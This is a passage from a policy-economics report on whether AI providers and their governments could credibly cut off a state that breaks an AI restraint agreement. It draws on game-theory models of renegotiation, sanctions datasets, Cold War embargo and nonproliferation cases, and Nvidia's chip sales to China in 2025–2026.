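| Punishment continues | 5 | 4.05 |
| Provider accepts the proposal | 6.8 | 4.12 |
| Provider rejects the proposal | 6.95 | 4.03 |

Both sides would be better off forgiving the breach than continuing the punishment. But the provider gains even more by rejecting a proposal to do so, because the recipient then has to accept stricter terms, with fewer tolerated breakouts. The recipient foresees this and proposes nothing, so the punishment continues although it hurts both sides.

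Under Farrell and Maskin's test, a provider that cannot collect a fine has to tolerate breakouts in about 31 percent of periods. Under Safronov and Strulovici's, breakouts can be as rare as the two sides like, provided both are patient enough and the recipient averages at least slightly more than 4. (Their theorem does not settle the exact case of 7 and 4.) Renegotiation still limits how severe a punishment can be. When the players can make proposals often, no plan can hold the recipient's average below 4, whereas without renegotiation a plan could push it close to 3.

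The result depends on both sides knowing in advance what will follow a rejected offer and acting accordingly. Governments might find this hard to arrange. A diplomat can sound out the other side informally, and a provider that is eager to resume sales may not treat the approach as an offence.

### How many countries can enforce a treaty?

The temptation to forgive can grow with the number of countries that have to punish. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, studies treaties to supply a global public good, such as protection of the ozone layer, which benefits every country whether or not it contributes. Each of *N* identical countries chooses in every period whether to contribute. If *z* of them do so, the payoffs are:

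- *bz* for a country that does not contribute
- *dz* − *c* for a country that does

Here *c* is the cost of contributing, and *b* and *d* measure how much a country gains from each contribution. Barrett assumes that *c* > *d* ≥ *b*. He also assumes that each country does better in a single round by not contributing, although the group does best if all contribute.

The treaty uses a strategy called Getting-Even. If one country fails to contribute for a period, it must contribute in the next period while all the others hold back. This is penance again, with the offender's contribution as the fine. Each punisher gets *b*, the benefit of that one contribution. If the punishers forgave the offence and everyone contributed, each would get *dN* − *c*. They are willing to punish only if

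*b* ≥ *dN* − *c*, which means *N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*.

Suppose *b* and *d* are both 1 and *c* is 3. The formula gives a limit of four countries. With four, each punisher gets 1 from the offender's contribution and would also get 4 − 3 = 1 from forgiving, so it has no reason to forgive. With five, each would get 5 − 3 = 2 from forgiving, so the punishers would rather forgive. In Barrett's example, *b* and *d* are the same but *c* is 149, so the limit is 150 countries.

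Barrett finds that large groups can enforce a treaty of this kind only when it achieves little, because members would lose too much by suspending a valuable one. When contributing costs 149, full cooperation among 150 countries leaves each only 1 better off. If contributing cost 3, full cooperation would leave each 147 better off, but a group of more than four countries could not sustain it. This result concerns full cooperation, and Barrett leaves open how much partial cooperation a larger group could sustain.

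Letting only some of the countries punish does not raise the limit, because those that kept contributing would suffer when the others held back and would want to forgive. When *b* equals *d*, Barrett finds the same limit even if governments always keep the treaties they sign, because a government can still refuse to sign.

Barrett's model does not apply directly to a cutoff of AI services. A country that stops protecting the ozone layer harms all the others, and the harm grows with the number of countries that stop. A provider that stops serving one recipient takes nothing from other providers, and its own loss need not grow as more of them cut the recipient off. Barrett excludes trade agreements from the analysis. He points out that threatening trade sanctions can work where threatening to withdraw a public good does not, and that such sanctions deterred countries from staying outside the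 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. His model is a better guide to a group of states that restrain their own AI development and threaten to resume it if one of them cheats.

Adding providers raises the total fine if each has its own loss to recover. In the worked example, the recipient would pay at most 6 to have its service back. That would compensate two providers that lose 3 each, but not three. If the providers divided the same sales, their combined loss might be little more than a single provider's.

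### Separate deals with individual providers

With several providers, the recipient could seek forgiveness from just one, privately offering to buy more if that provider resumes sales. Farrell and Maskin doubted whether their concept was suitable for more than two players because a smaller group might reach its own agreement.

Earlier research suggested that such side deals could seriously weaken collective punishment. The economists Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast studied medieval merchant guilds, which imposed embargoes on cities whose rulers failed to protect their members' property. A merchant could profit by trading with an embargoed city while the others stayed away.

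Ali, Miller and Yang (2017) are more optimistic in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*. In their main model, members of a community meet in pairs and choose how much effort to make for each other. If everyone can see what happens in every meeting, the possibility of renegotiation does not reduce cooperation. An offender works for the next partner it meets and gets nothing in return, while everyone else continues to cooperate. The partner gains from this, so it has no reason to forgive. Ali and colleagues explain that earlier studies were more pessimistic partly because they required both sides of a relationship to suffer equally during a punishment.

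Renegotiation does cause a loss if each pair sees only its own meetings. A member may not know that the person they meet has cheated someone else, and so cannot demand penance. Two members who discover that both have been cheating also have an incentive to start cooperating again. But the loss is small relative to the total in a large community, where news of a breach spreads quickly compared with how often any one pair meets.

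The closest case to an AI agreement is a firm that employs several workers and may fail to pay them. No worker can see how the firm treats the others, but the workers can talk to each other. When the firm cheats one worker, the others hear of it and also stop working. To win each of them back, the firm must pay wages for a time without getting any work. Ali and colleagues find that the firm and its workers can achieve as much as they could if renegotiation were impossible. A recipient with several providers would be in the firm's position. If it cheated one, it would have to pay each provider for a period without service to win them back.

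Two conditions of this model may not hold for AI. A worker who stops working saves the effort, but a provider that stops selling at a profit loses that profit, so the recipient must pay more before the provider is willing to wait. The model also assumes that the firm cannot replace its workers from outside the group. A recipient that could replace half of its lost service elsewhere would still prefer breakout to restraint, so it would not do penance.

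## What have governments done when cutting off a partner was costly?

Since 1945, governments have threatened or imposed economic sanctions well over a thousand times, often against countries whose trade or cooperation they valued. Researchers have counted how many of these threats governments carried out, but the counts provide little evidence about the threats that would most harm the government carrying them out. This section therefore also describes a few well-documented episodes, including what each government stood to lose and what it did.

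### What the sanctions data count

The largest collection of cases is the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset, which Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) describe in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*. It contains 1,412 cases. A threat needs only to raise the possibility of sanctions and identify the conduct that might bring them on, so an official's remark or a draft law can count. The researchers close a case if a year passes after a threat without further mention of sanctions.

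Sanctions in this sense include cutting aid and suspending economic agreements, so many of the cases resemble withdrawing a benefit. But 48 percent of them are purely trade disputes, in which the threatening country's producers may welcome import restrictions.

Governments imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567. These totals don't measure how often governments carry out their threats, because some of the 845 had no public threat beforehand, and in 262 of the 567 the threat led the target to make concessions or negotiate a settlement before any sanctions began. In the other 305, the government dropped the threat, the dispute reached a stalemate or was still going on, or the researchers could not determine the outcome.

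*Talking to the Hand* (Morgan and Kobayashi, 2021) comes closer to measuring how often governments follow through on their threats. It uses the 625 threats for which the dataset has enough information.

| What happened after the threat | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The target gave in, wholly or partly | 134 | 21% |
| The target did not give in, and the government imposed sanctions | 285 | 46% |
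| The target did not give in, and the government imposed none | 206 | 33% |

When the target did not give in, governments imposed sanctions 58 percent of the time. The last row includes negotiated settlements, so governments backed down outright in fewer than 42 percent of these cases. A recipient that knew only this record would estimate the chance of a cutoff at a little over one-half, but the recipient in the worked example keeps its promise only if that chance is above three-quarters.

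The dataset also rates the expected cost to the threatening country as minor, major or severe. In Morgan and Kobayashi's simplest analysis, threats with a major or severe cost were less likely to succeed, as we would expect if targets doubted them. The result was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for trade, alliances, types of government and the clarity of the demand. The smaller sample may be part of the reason, because missing data reduced the number of cases from 625 to 434 while the estimated effect shrank only slightly.

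Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013) tried every combination of 18 possible influences on success in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, running more than 262,000 statistical models on cases from 1971 to 2000. The sender's cost appeared to help about as often as it appeared to hurt. Both results concern whether the target gave in, so they don't answer the main question here, which is whether governments carried out costly threats. Morgan and Kobayashi's main analysis of which threats governments carried out omits the sender's cost.

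Morgan and Kobayashi also suspect that researchers misjudge the cost of cutting off trade. A ban on trade worth $3 million a year does not cost the banning country's companies $3 million every year, because they look for other customers or other business. Once they have adjusted, the ban costs them little more. Companies in the target country adjust too. A long cutoff may therefore cost the provider less than its lost sales suggest, but it may also stop hurting the recipient.

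### Threats that never appear in the record

A count of threats is misleading if governments choose carefully when to make them. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) explains this with the simplest case, in which each side knows exactly what the other would do. A government makes no threat if it would rather put up with the offence than impose sanctions, and a target that would rather give in than suffer sanctions does so as soon as it is threatened. Every threat would then succeed, and nobody would impose sanctions. The sanctions we observe come mostly from disputes in which one side misjudged the other or the target was determined to resist.

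Drezner found that only five of the 116 cases in an older, widely used collection ended with a threat, and its compilers judged four of those complete successes. Many others probably escaped notice, because both governments often prefer secrecy. The target doesn't want to be seen giving in, and the government that made the threat may want to spare an ally embarrassment or hide that it backed down. Morgan (2025) concludes in the encyclopaedia entry *Sanction threats* that sanctions look much more useful once threats are included.

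The missing cases affect estimates of governments' willingness to carry out threats, as well as estimates of how often threats succeed. Suppose 100 governments each have a partner that might break a condition. In 50 cases, the partner believes the threat and complies. In 30, the government makes no threat because it knows a cutoff would do it too much harm. In the remaining 20, the partner resists, and the governments carry out 12 threats and drop eight. A researcher would report that governments followed through 60 percent of the time. If the 30 silent governments had also had to make threats and then failed to carry them out, the rate would have been 12 in 50, or 24 percent.

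The provider in an AI agreement would be in the position of those 30 governments. It would have to write down its threat before knowing what a cutoff would cost, so it could not stay silent when the cost turned out to be high. The nearest historical parallel is a law that requires sanctions against any country that takes a specified action. The United States passed several such laws about nuclear weapons, and Pakistan violated their terms while it was an indispensable ally.

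### Grain for the Soviet Union

The American grain embargo of 1980 is the clearest case of a government giving up profitable sales. Under a five-year agreement that began in 1976, the Soviet Union promised to buy at least 6 million tons of American wheat and corn a year and could buy up to 8 million without further permission. In October 1979, after a poor Soviet harvest, the United States approved much larger sales without any condition about Soviet conduct abroad. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December therefore did not violate the terms of the grain trade.

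On 4 January 1980, President Carter suspended the shipment of about 18 million tons of farm products to the Soviet Union. *Suspension of Grain Sales to Soviet Union* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, explains that the suspension covered only grain beyond the 8 million tons already promised. The United States had promised those 8 million tons in an agreement and added the rest later.

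American farmers and grain traders stood to lose most when the United States suspended grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980. Sales of corn and wheat to the Soviet Union fell from about $2.2 billion in 1979 to $0.9 billion in 1980, according to the CIA's *Impact of Trade Embargo with USSR on U.S. Economy*. The government assumed $2.5 billion of exporters' contracts, bought grain directly from farmers and lent them more per bushel through its price-support loans. GAO's *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting the Impact of the Soviet Grain Sales Suspension* (1981) describes this as the first federal attempt to offset the effect of such a suspension on American agriculture. Total American farm exports still rose to a record in 1980, because other countries bought more.

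The Soviet Union also found other partners. It imported about 6 million tons less grain in the first half of 1980 than it would have without the embargo, but Argentina declined to limit its sales and signed a five-year supply agreement. Zeimetz (1987), in *Effects on the USSR of the 1980 U.S. Embargo on Agricultural Exports*, found little short-term effect on Soviet livestock, the embargo's main target. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo* argued at the time that tighter controls, with help from other suppliers, would have made Soviet citizens feel the effects.

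Ronald Reagan had promised during his election campaign to end the grain embargo, and he lifted it on 24 April 1981. Soviet troops remained in Afghanistan until 1989. The American share of the Soviet grain market had dropped as soon as the embargo began, and Zeimetz found that it had still not recovered years later, though she attributes this partly to other causes, such as stronger competition among exporters.

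Buyers already had reasons to doubt American reliability. farmdoc daily (2018), an agricultural economics site, counts four American embargoes or moratoria on farm exports between 1973 and 1980 and suggests that they did more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. The first, in 1973, stopped soybean exports to every country because prices at home were high. *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture*, a report by the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, concluded that embargoes did not cause the farm crisis of the 1980s, although some farmers blamed them for their troubles.

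The United States faced a similar choice in December 1981, when Poland's communist government declared martial law with Soviet support. The CIA document, from about this period, estimates that another embargo would add at least $6–8 billion to federal farm spending. Reagan suspended Soviet airline flights and licences for high-technology exports, and he postponed talks on a new grain agreement, but he let grain shipments continue. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a five-year grain agreement in 1983.

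Congress also made future grain embargoes harder. The farm act of 1981 required the government to compensate farmers if it singled out their crops for certain kinds of embargo, and the Futures Trading Act of 1982 protected export contracts already signed if delivery was due within 270 days. The compensation rule made an embargo more expensive for the government, but it could also make one easier to impose because it gave farmers less reason to object.

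### Aid to Pakistan

In 1976, Congress passed the Symington Amendment, which barred American aid to countries that imported equipment for enriching uranium without placing all their nuclear facilities under international inspection. In April 1979, the Carter administration concluded that Pakistan was secretly building an enrichment plant and cut off most aid.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan eight months later made Pakistan more valuable to the United States, because the Afghan resistance depended on Pakistan for bases and supply routes. Stopping aid would have saved the American government money, so its loss from a cutoff would have been almost entirely strategic. Secretary of State George Shultz warned Reagan in November 1982 that without the support of Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, the resistance would be effectively dead.

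Carter offered Pakistan $400 million in early 1980, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". The Reagan administration then agreed on $3.2 billion over six years, half of it military, and separately sold Pakistan 40 F-16 fighter aircraft. In 1981, Congress allowed the president to waive the Symington Amendment for Pakistan, which continued to work on a nuclear bomb throughout this period.

In 1985, Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which applied only to Pakistan. Each year, the president had to certify in writing that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its acquiring one. Without this certificate, aid and arms sales had to stop. The law made the cutoff the default, just as the "snapback" clause of the later Iran nuclear deal made the return of United Nations sanctions the default.

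The amendment required a cutoff only if Pakistan possessed a nuclear device, and several of its supporters in Congress wanted to keep aid flowing and prevent a stricter rule. Reagan certified every year that Pakistan did not have a device, and George H. W. Bush did the same in October 1989. In 1987, American agents arrested a Pakistani-born businessman who was trying to buy special steel for enrichment equipment, which triggered another law requiring a cutoff. Reagan acknowledged the violation in January 1988 and waived the penalty at the same time.

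The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990, Bush declined to certify Pakistan, which stopped a programme worth more than $500 million a year. The United States also withheld 28 F-16s for which Pakistan had paid about $658 million, and the two governments did not settle the matter until 1998. For years, Pakistanis cited the aircraft as proof that the United States was an unreliable partner.

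The United States probably enforced its condition both because it needed Pakistan less and because it had stronger evidence about Pakistan's weapons programme. The timing suggests the first reason, but Bush had still signed the certificate eight months after the Soviet withdrawal, so the end of the occupation was not enough by itself. By 1990, American intelligence had concluded that Pakistan had gone further towards a usable weapon, which made it hard for a president to sign the certificate honestly.

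The earlier changes in policy are easier to interpret. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 and offered it again in January 1980, although Pakistan had done nothing to satisfy the nuclear condition. The invasion of Afghanistan can explain the renewed offer.

The 1990 cutoff did not restore the restraint the condition was meant to secure. In 1992, Pakistan's foreign secretary acknowledged that his country could build a bomb and said it had frozen production of highly enriched uranium. Congress relaxed the penalties in 1995, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

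### A reprocessing plant for South Korea

The American threat to cut off South Korea worked, and the United States never had to carry it out. President Park Chung-hee began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions. He then arranged to buy a French plant for reprocessing spent reactor fuel, which would have given him access to plutonium. South Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, but the treaty allows reprocessing under inspection, so the American demand that Park give up the plant went beyond his legal obligations.

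The Ford administration demanded that South Korea cancel the French plant. It withheld support for loans to finance an American reactor that South Korea wanted, and in December 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, warned that Seoul was also risking its wider partnership with the United States. Carrying out the threat in full would have cost an American company a reactor sale and damaged an alliance under which the United States kept about 40,000 troops in South Korea. South Korea gave up the plant in January 1976. In *The Two Koreas*, the journalist Don Oberdorfer writes that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld repeated the threat a few months later, saying the United States would review the whole relationship if South Korea insisted on nuclear weapons.

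Several things made this costly threat easier to believe. The United States could start by withholding the reactor loans, which would hurt it much less than withdrawing its troops. It had also just abandoned South Vietnam and had already reduced its forces in Korea, so Park had reason to think that it might leave. His doubts about American protection had also led him to seek a bomb, so the same reputation that made the threat more believable made giving up the bomb less attractive. The demand was also modest, since South Korea could give up the plant and keep its civilian reactors. France accepted the cancellation, and no other supplier took its place.

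A recipient that gives in once may test the threat again when it thinks it won't be caught. South Korea continued weapons-related research less conspicuously for some years. In Taiwan, the United States had to intervene repeatedly. Taiwan's government promised in 1976 not to reprocess fuel, but American officials found more suspicious work the next year and again in the 1980s. They had the main research reactor shut down in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected with evidence of the programme.

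The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that American sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible through legislation, but have failed to stop programmes already under way. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries began such programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. Countries that depended more on the United States were less likely to start one.

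Pakistan fits Miller's pattern, but South Korea and Taiwan gave way after starting their programmes. Both relied on the United States for their defence and had no comparable protector to turn to. Other causes, including the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, could explain the decline in new programmes, but they less easily explain the link with dependence. That link also supports the selection argument, because a state that never starts a programme is not sanctioned for one and so is missing from any count of sanctions.

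### Cambodia's trade preferences

The European Union lets the least developed countries export everything except arms to it duty-free. Under a 2012 regulation, it can withdraw this privilege from a country that seriously and systematically violates the principles of certain human rights and labour conventions. In November 2017, Cambodia's Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party, and in July 2018 the ruling party won every seat in parliament.

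The EU had little money at stake, since a withdrawal would raise prices for European importers but bring in customs revenue. It had more reason to worry about Cambodia's more than 700,000 garment workers, most of them women, and about pushing the government closer to China. In January 2019, Prime Minister Hun Sen tried to make a cutoff more painful by warning that if the EU wanted the opposition dead, it should withdraw the preferences.

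The European Commission opened the formal procedure in February 2019 and announced its decision a year later. From 12 August 2020, Cambodia paid ordinary duties on some of its garments and footwear and on all its sugar and travel goods, such as suitcases and handbags. These products, worth around €1 billion a year, made up about a fifth of its exports to the EU. The Commission spared newer industries and more valuable garments to protect jobs and encourage the economy to diversify.

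Cambodia made some gestures while the decision was pending. It eased the house arrest of the opposition leader Kem Sokha in November 2019 and changed its law on trade unions. But it didn't restore his party, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to 27 years. Cambodia signed a free trade agreement with China two months after the duties took effect.

A partial withdrawal reduced the provider's loss and the harm to workers, but it left the government with four-fifths of the benefit. Hun Sen might have refused even under a full withdrawal, because readmitting the opposition could have threatened his hold on power.

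### Money and strategic need

A government that cuts off a partner may lose an alliance, so its losses and its strategic needs partly overlap as explanations for what it does. The two are easier to compare if we separate the money that the government and its companies would lose from the government's need for the partner's cooperation.

| Decision | Money at stake for the provider | Need for the recipient's cooperation | What the provider did |
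|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, January 1980 | High | Low | Suspended most additional grain sales |
| Soviet Union, December 1981 | High | Low | Kept selling grain and imposed other sanctions |
| Pakistan, April 1979 | None, since stopping saved money | Moderate | Cut off most aid |
| Pakistan, 1981–89 | Little | Very high | Waived the rules and certified Pakistan |
| Pakistan, October 1990 | Some, through arms sales | Lower | Cut off aid and arms |
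| South Korea, 1975–76 | Some, through a reactor sale | High | Threatened, and did not have to act |
| Cambodia, 2020 | Little | Low | Withdrew about a fifth of the preferences |

Strategic need explains these decisions better than money alone. The United States suspended grain sales when it had billions of dollars to lose, and it kept aiding Pakistan when stopping would have saved money. Strategic need also explains why aid to Pakistan resumed after the invasion of Afghanistan. Aid to Africa fits this explanation too, since donors there enforced their conditions more readily after the Cold War.

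But strategic need does not explain why the United States resumed grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981 or why it did not cut them off again that December. Relations between the two countries had not improved. By then, American farmers had been through one embargo, and a president had won an election after promising to end it. Commercial losses did not prevent the first embargo, but they made it smaller and shorter, and they probably helped prevent a second.

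A government can also offset a financial loss more easily than a strategic one. The United States bought out the grain traders within months, but it had no substitute for Pakistan's border with Afghanistan. Domestic political support also matters. Bell et al. (2023) argue that domestic consensus gave American commitments on nuclear weapons their long-term credibility. The grain embargo lacked such consensus, so the Soviet Union had reason to expect it would not last.

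We cannot estimate from these cases how often threats fail when carrying them out would harm the provider. The cases are well known because something dramatic happened, and none involves a government that privately decided a cutoff would do it too much harm and never raised the subject. It is also easy to judge strategic need once we know what the government did. None of the providers was a company deciding for itself, and in the grain case, the closest to a commercial sale, the recipient had not accepted any condition in advance.

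These cases also do not show that cutoffs are useless. The Soviet Union, Pakistan and Cambodia all refused to reverse course, but if the selection argument is right, governments willing to give way would have done so before the cutoff, as South Korea did.

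## Would AI companies and their governments cut off a paying state?

In most of the sanctions cases, a government decided and companies absorbed the losses or lobbied to avoid them. An AI service would usually belong to a company, which would either switch it off by choice or wait for its government to order it to. The company and the government have different reasons to keep supplying the service, so a recipient judging whether the threat is credible has to consider both.

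### Splitting the provider in two

The worked example treated the provider as one party, but its payoffs can easily be divided between the company and its government. The company gets the profit of 2. The government gets the 5 from restraint and loses a further 1 when a cutoff damages an alliance.

| | Company's payoff | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint, supply continues | 2 | 5 |
| Breakout, supply continues | 2 | 0 |
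| Breakout, then cutoff | 0 | −1 |

The company earns 2 per period whether or not the recipient keeps its promise. Restraint also makes the world safer for the company's owners, but they share that benefit with everyone else and cannot charge for it. At a discount factor of 0.9, a four-period cutoff that restores restraint is worth an average of about 1.3 per period to the company, while continuing to sell is worth 2. The cutoff loses the company money however patient it is, because it gives up sales now and later earns only what it earned before.

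The government has more to gain than the company. If it ignored the company's profit, it would accept a cutoff of up to 17 periods to restore restraint, compared with nine for a provider that counted the profit as its own. If it collected a quarter of the profit through taxes or a charge on exports, its limit would fall to 13.

A threat to cut off a paying state is more believable when the government makes the decision rather than the company, but less so as the government's share of the proceeds grows. The government can order a company to stop, as the United States did with Claude Fable 5. But it may want the tax revenue, a large foreign market for its industry, or good relations with the recipient, and the company will use these interests to argue against a cutoff.

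A company that wants to keep a customer can ask for an exemption or read the rules as narrowly as its lawyers allow, without openly refusing to comply. It also knows more than the government about how the customer uses the service, so it can delay a cutoff without disobeying anyone if it doesn't look hard for evidence of a breach.

### How much revenue is at risk

A company's yearly loss from a cutoff can be estimated as follows:

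profit on the state's purchases + equipment costs the company still has to pay − what that equipment earns from other customers

Profit here means what remains after all costs, including equipment. Income from new customers is net of the cost of serving them. The company can usually put computers in its home country to other work, but it often cannot do this with a data centre in the recipient's territory, so the data centre tends to stay stranded.

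In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a state pays an AI company $1,000 million a year. Running the service costs the company $200 million a year, which it saves if it stops providing the service. The equipment costs another $500 million a year whether or not anyone uses it, so the company's annual profit is $300 million. One-fifth of the equipment is in a data centre the company built in the state's territory, and the rest is in the company's home country.

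| $ million a year | Spare capacity | Scarce computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on the state's purchases | 300 | 300 |
| Equipment costs that continue | 500 | 500 |
| Earned from other customers | 0 | −640 |
| **Loss from the cutoff** | **800** | **160** |

If the company has spare capacity, nobody else wants the computers, and it loses $800 million. If computing power is scarce, waiting customers take over the equipment at home for the same price. They pay $800 million and cost $160 million to serve, which reduces the company's loss to $160 million, all from the idle local data centre. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the cutoff costs 1.6 percent of revenue in the first case and about 0.3 percent in the second.

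The company may lose nothing by cutting the state off. If the state's contract fixed its price before demand rose, and the waiting customers would now pay 20 percent more, the company would break even. If they would pay more than that, it would gain.

Scarcity also makes the company's promise to keep supplying less credible, because a supplier that can easily sell elsewhere is tempted to drop a recipient that has kept its word, or to serve it last. Scarcity may also end before the cutoff does. A company that expected a glut next year would estimate next year's loss at closer to $800 million.

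### Nvidia and the Chinese market

Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, is the best-documented case. Its Chinese customers were mostly companies, and nobody offered them chips as a reward for restraint. The case is therefore evidence of how a supplier behaves when it may lose a large market, but only indirect evidence of how it would treat a violator.

China once accounted for as much as 20 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to The Daily Upside's *China Market Fallout Overshadows Nvidia's Blockbuster Sales Growth*. In April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier export controls. Capacity's *Nvidia flags China restrictions as business threat* reports that Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the rule took effect, then lost $2.5 billion in sales. The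 lost sales equalled about 6 percent of that quarter's revenue of $44.1 billion.

Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and for supplies it had already agreed to buy, according to NZ Herald's *Why Nvidia's dominance faces new challenges despite strong earnings*. This is the kind of stranded investment described in the hypothetical, because Nvidia had built the H20 for one market, and customers who could buy its better chips had little reason to want it.

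Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then persuaded President Trump to allow the sales again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. By that August, the US government had still not published a regulation to put the arrangement into effect, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). Nvidia hoped to sell between $2 billion and $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October. It sold about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, partly because the Chinese government was discouraging purchases.

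In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the conditions that followed in January. The chips had to pass through the United States for testing, and the government charged a 25 percent tariff on them there. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers or reduce the supply available to Americans. A Chinese buyer that followed every rule could still lose its chips to an American buyer if they were scarce, which undermines the promise to supply them.

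The Commerce Department showed Nvidia a draft of these conditions, and Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps other Chinese customers for comments. Nvidia's lawyer then presented the customers' position to US agencies, according to a congressional summary reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). It is unclear whether the department accepted any of their changes, and the department says it has long discussed conditions with licence applicants. Still, Nvidia was passing its customers' requests to its own government, much as the companies in Villanger's aid model press a donor on the recipient's behalf.

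Suppliers can also be slow to find violations. For years Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting restricted chips to China. After Huang testified behind closed doors on 1 December 2026, Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang now agreed that some had been diverted, according to UNN's *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledged the diversion of AI chips to China* (2026).

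### A market that turned out to be cheap to lose

The number of chips Washington approved is a poor guide to how many Nvidia delivered. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. But in May Nvidia reported no revenue from H200 sales to China, because Beijing was withholding approval to favour Chinese chipmakers.

Deliveries picked up later in the year. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers. On 17 November, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that it was no longer shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China.

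American law did not require this halt, since the licences remained available. But the halt is weak evidence that a company will choose to give up a good customer, because Beijing was already blocking most deliveries, American lawmakers were pressing Nvidia, and Huang, the most vocal advocate of the sales, had resigned five days earlier over his personal conduct.

The halt is better evidence about cost. The $2.4 billion was about 2 percent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter. At Nvidia's average gross margin of 74.8 percent, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), that revenue yielded about $1.8 billion before research and other overheads. Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter without any data-centre computing sales to China.

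Scarcity is the likely reason. A year earlier, Nvidia (2025) had announced that "cloud GPUs", the processors that data centres rent to customers, "are sold out". The day before Kress spoke, the US government had barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that this rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. Kress replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because the backlog of orders was so large (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026).

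In terms of the estimate above, Kress was claiming that sales to other customers would cancel the loss. An executive speaking to investors has an incentive to say so, but the forecast gives her some support. That could change quickly, because Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months. If demand fell short of those commitments, Nvidia would have excess stock to sell, and losing its Chinese customers would cost it far more.

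### What the American government wanted

The government's direct share of these sales was small. If the 25 percent tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion, it raised $600 million in the quarter, while the federal government collects about $5 trillion a year. That revenue could give the officials who negotiated the tariff a reason to defend the trade, but it is unlikely to decide national policy.

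Market share seems to have mattered more. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the H200 sales as a way to strengthen American technology. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued that a ban would push Chinese companies to build their own chips, while sales would keep them dependent on American ones. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued against selling. Each position suits the company that holds it, since Nvidia would sell the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

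The US government also had interests outside AI. China supplies 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment, and had suspended a ban on exporting it to the United States as part of a trade truce. After Washington tightened its chip rules on 16 November, Beijing threatened countermeasures. A week later it extended the suspension, and a Chinese airline ordered 50 Boeing jets. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* found no evidence that either move was connected to the chip dispute, but it quotes a Chinese scholar as saying that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch".

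In the same weeks, the Trump administration worked to bring Huang back as head of Nvidia. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that officials offered the company assurances and said the president was acting out of economic concerns. The board had ruled out his return, but it reinstated him. The administration was restricting China's access to chips while helping the best-known advocate of selling them. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes divisions within the administration and says Beijing was relying on its relationship with the president to hold off further controls. A recipient in an AI agreement could use a similar relationship to avoid a cutoff, and would need to persuade only the official with the power to grant a waiver.

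China's behaviour suggests that a threat to cut off rented foreign computing power would carry more weight than a threat to withhold H200 chips. Beijing turned away most of the H200s it could have had, so a threat to withhold them would have had little force. But the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent said that the rule on foreign data centres "sets everyone back in China", as The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had expected nearly a third of China's advanced computing power to come from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027. Chinese companies wanted that computing power, and the United States could cut it off without recovering any chips from China.

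### Companies that chose to stop

AI companies have cut off customers without an order from their government. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended its ban on users in China and certain other places to any organisation more than 50 percent owned by companies based there, wherever the organisation operated. The ban also covered access through other firms' cloud services. Three months later, Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate for Anthropic that no other frontier AI company had such a rule.

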